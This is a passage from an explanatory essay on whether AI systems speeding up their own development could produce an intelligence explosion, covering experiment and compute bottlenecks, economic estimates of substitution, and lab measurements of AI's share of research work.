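Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*, and Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Decoder and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company that trusts its agents enough can let them review one another's code, but it has no similarly simple way to shorten a training run.

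Researchers have some control over the waiting time that the formula treats as fixed. An agent can prepare other experiments while the first one runs. If the company has enough chips for ten experiments at once, it gets ten results every five days instead of one. Computing power then limits the research more than waiting does. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when the result of one determines what to try next.

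Researchers can also use smaller runs. If a proxy experiment takes half a day and the agents' work takes another half a day, the cycle shrinks from ten days to one. That is a 10x speedup instead of 1.8x, as long as the small run gives the right answer.

Choosing better experiments would also help. If AI researchers needed half as many experiments to find each improvement, progress would be twice as fast for every entry in the table. Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But single decisions are easier than running a whole project, and agents given several days to work on an open question have abandoned good ideas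 too early.

Slow feedback makes research judgment, the ability to choose experiments well, the hardest skill to train. A company could therefore have agents that write code almost instantly but still waste its chips on poor experiments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows for this by modelling research judgment separately from coding. In its model, automating coding lets a company run more experiments until it runs short of chips, while better judgment lets it learn more from each one.

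### Training each new generation

After the experiments end, the company still has to train a new model with what it has learned. A frontier training run can take months, so training could set a minimum length for each round of improvement.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two questions: whether the effect of an improvement grows or shrinks from one development cycle to the next, and how long a cycle takes. If the effect grows by 20% per cycle, it is about six times as large after ten cycles. Those ten cycles would take two and a half years at three months each, but seven and a half years at nine months each. Long training runs can therefore slow a takeoff without stopping it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly concludes that, for technology in general, a few extra years between research and its benefits would delay rapid progress but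 not prevent it.

Developers can also shorten the training runs. If better algorithms make training four times as efficient, a company can use the whole gain to train a more capable model in the same time, or use part of it to halve the training time and get a smaller improvement in capability. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need no new training run. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies takeoff, has argued that retraining would slow a software explosion but wouldn't prevent it.

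### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Over several years, the limit on AI research depends more on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips than on any single wait. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, thinking and computing power are substitutes, and a company with enough AI researchers can keep speeding up its research on the same chips. A shortage of either holds back the research when the elasticity is below 1, because the two are then complements.

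The table shows how much faster research would go if thinking increased and computing power stayed the same, assuming both matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times as much thinking | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as a research cycle in which half the time goes on waiting.

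In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the real value from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion driven by software alone plausible.

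They then assumed instead that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The estimates conflict because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. As the price of computing power fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing power for staff. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if staff couldn't replace them.

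Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and their staff numbers included people who did no research. They also assumed that every company's research always used a third as much computation as its training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year put 90% of its research and development computation into experiments and 10% into final training runs. The method depends on changes over time, so a wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio varied. If it varied a lot, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

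In their model, there is also a limit to how much small experiments can help. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many runs. This is a huge gain, but it comes only once. For small experiments to sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize doubt that software alone could produce an explosion, because they think algorithmic progress has depended on growing amounts of computing power for experiments. But according to Whitfill and Wu, Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier research found that returns to research might be high enough for an explosion if thinking could replace computing power, though the evidence was mixed.

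### Estimates of the feedback loop

Several economists have tried to calculate whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the process to continue without more chips or people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by a team led by METR's Tom Cunningham, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The team assumes that each doubling requires twice as much research effort as the one before. For the process to continue, the extra 4.5 points must therefore make AI at least twice as useful for research, or roughly 15% more useful per point.

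The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

A survey at OpenAI also suggests a smaller effect. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. A team that lost 30% of its computing power would probably lose at most 30% of its output, so the answer suggests that agents make research at most about 1.4 times as productive. When asked separately about staff, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team. People may be poor at judging such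 trades, and some may have assumed that they would still have older agents.

The 9% is an average, so the gain per point could also have changed recently. If it had been 3% over the first eight points and 15% over the last eight, the total would still be almost fourfold, but the feedback would now be at the threshold. Cunningham's team believes the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

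Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the common assumption in takeoff models that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research a chip can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips across more and more tasks.

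An explosion requires capability and efficiency to each more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. In Tadepalli's central estimate, capability doubles 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times, but the 95% ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. Efficiency doubled fewer times than capability in 80% of the simulations.

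The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which mostly measure work that a program can score. If AI improved a third as fast at the rest of research, the central estimate would still be high enough. The bigger problem is that the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If computing power also limited progress, the simulations would produce fewer explosions.

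### What AI companies measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, on an index from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

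This is a very fast increase in what people delegate, but the index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the research would take 74% as long, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The real speedup could be larger, because AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It could be smaller if supervising the agents takes people a long time.

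METR's later assessment comes closer to measuring speed. It put the acceleration at 1.9-fold, with perhaps 80% of that due to AI. METR also found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

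These numbers are consistent with Amdahl's law. Eighty per cent of the acceleration is a speedup of about 1.7 times. If AI made the engineers' own work four times as fast, as they reported, the formula gives a speedup of 1.7 when about 44% of the research cycle is spent waiting. Such a company would see the acceleration METR measured, but it could not exceed about 2.3 times its old speed unless it reduced the waiting. Test results don't directly measure research speed, so this is only a consistency check. An acceleration of this size can't show whether a much larger one is possible.

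Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Salvaggio points out that the company commissioned the report shortly before selling shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Naam's point about catching up with competitors also matters, because a company can't keep catching up once it leads.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Published experiments don't settle the question either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that modify themselves and finds that some have improved how they make later changes, but none has shown reliably accelerating improvement. It names feedback quality as one of the main constraints.

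### Three possible outcomes

The premises about slow feedback don't have to be true of every kind of work, and different combinations lead to different takeoffs.

| | Fast only in code and mathematics | Slow throughout | Fast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do long tasks need long training? | Mainly outside code and mathematics | Yes | No, or AI learns from very few attempts |
| Are there cheap substitutes for real outcomes? | For code and mathematics | For very little long work | For research judgment as well |
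| Can growth in computing power and efficiency cover the cost? | For code and mathematics | No | Yes |
| Can thinking replace large experiments? | For some improvements | No | Yes, or small experiments keep getting better |

The evidence so far best fits fast progress in code and mathematics alone. Agents have improved rapidly at work that a program can check, but researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Cunningham's team also thinks an acceleration limited to checkable work is more likely in the near term than a general one. That limited acceleration could include many of the optimisations that make AI cheaper to train and run. It might lead to major discoveries in mathematics and computational chemistry, with slow progress in fields where results are harder to check.

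High benchmark scores would be poor evidence that such an acceleration had spread. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI companies pick tests they know how to improve on and then concentrate on them. It argues that rapid gains and falling prices on those tests are a normal part of technological progress and don't mean that intelligence is rising equally fast.

An acceleration in code and mathematics could also be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a "growth spurt". For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on harder improvements, such as a new design to replace the Transformer, which may take large experiments to test. But an agent working on narrow problems might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer attempts, and this could speed up everything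 else.

Slow progress throughout requires much stronger assumptions. Long episodes would have to become too expensive even for software, where no slowdown is evident yet, and adding AI researchers would have to help little without more chips. Slow progress would be more plausible if growth in computing power slowed, which could happen around 2028 on OpenAI's spending plans, or whenever the economy can no longer support the investment. But more capable AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips, so a shortage might last only a few years.

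Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", give a different reason to expect slow change. They think much of what AI needs to learn comes from real use inside organisations, which adopt new tools slowly. This could hold back AI's effects on the economy even if AI research accelerated. Their argument therefore supports fast progress in code alone better than it supports slow progress everywhere.

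Progress would be fast throughout only if AI took over research judgment as well as coding, and if each improvement sped up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next. The resulting systems would also need to learn other kinds of work from very few real outcomes, because faster research on algorithms doesn't make a customer reply sooner or a robot's gripper close faster. If an agent needed ten updates on month-long projects instead of 1,000, it could wait for every result and still finish training in ten months. Better algorithms might reduce the number of updates that far, and Patel thinks they are also what robotics needs most.

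In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and experienced forecasters whether growth in effective computation would triple in speed by 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. The top of METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration little more than a year later is threefold, though that range uses a different measure and covers only one company.
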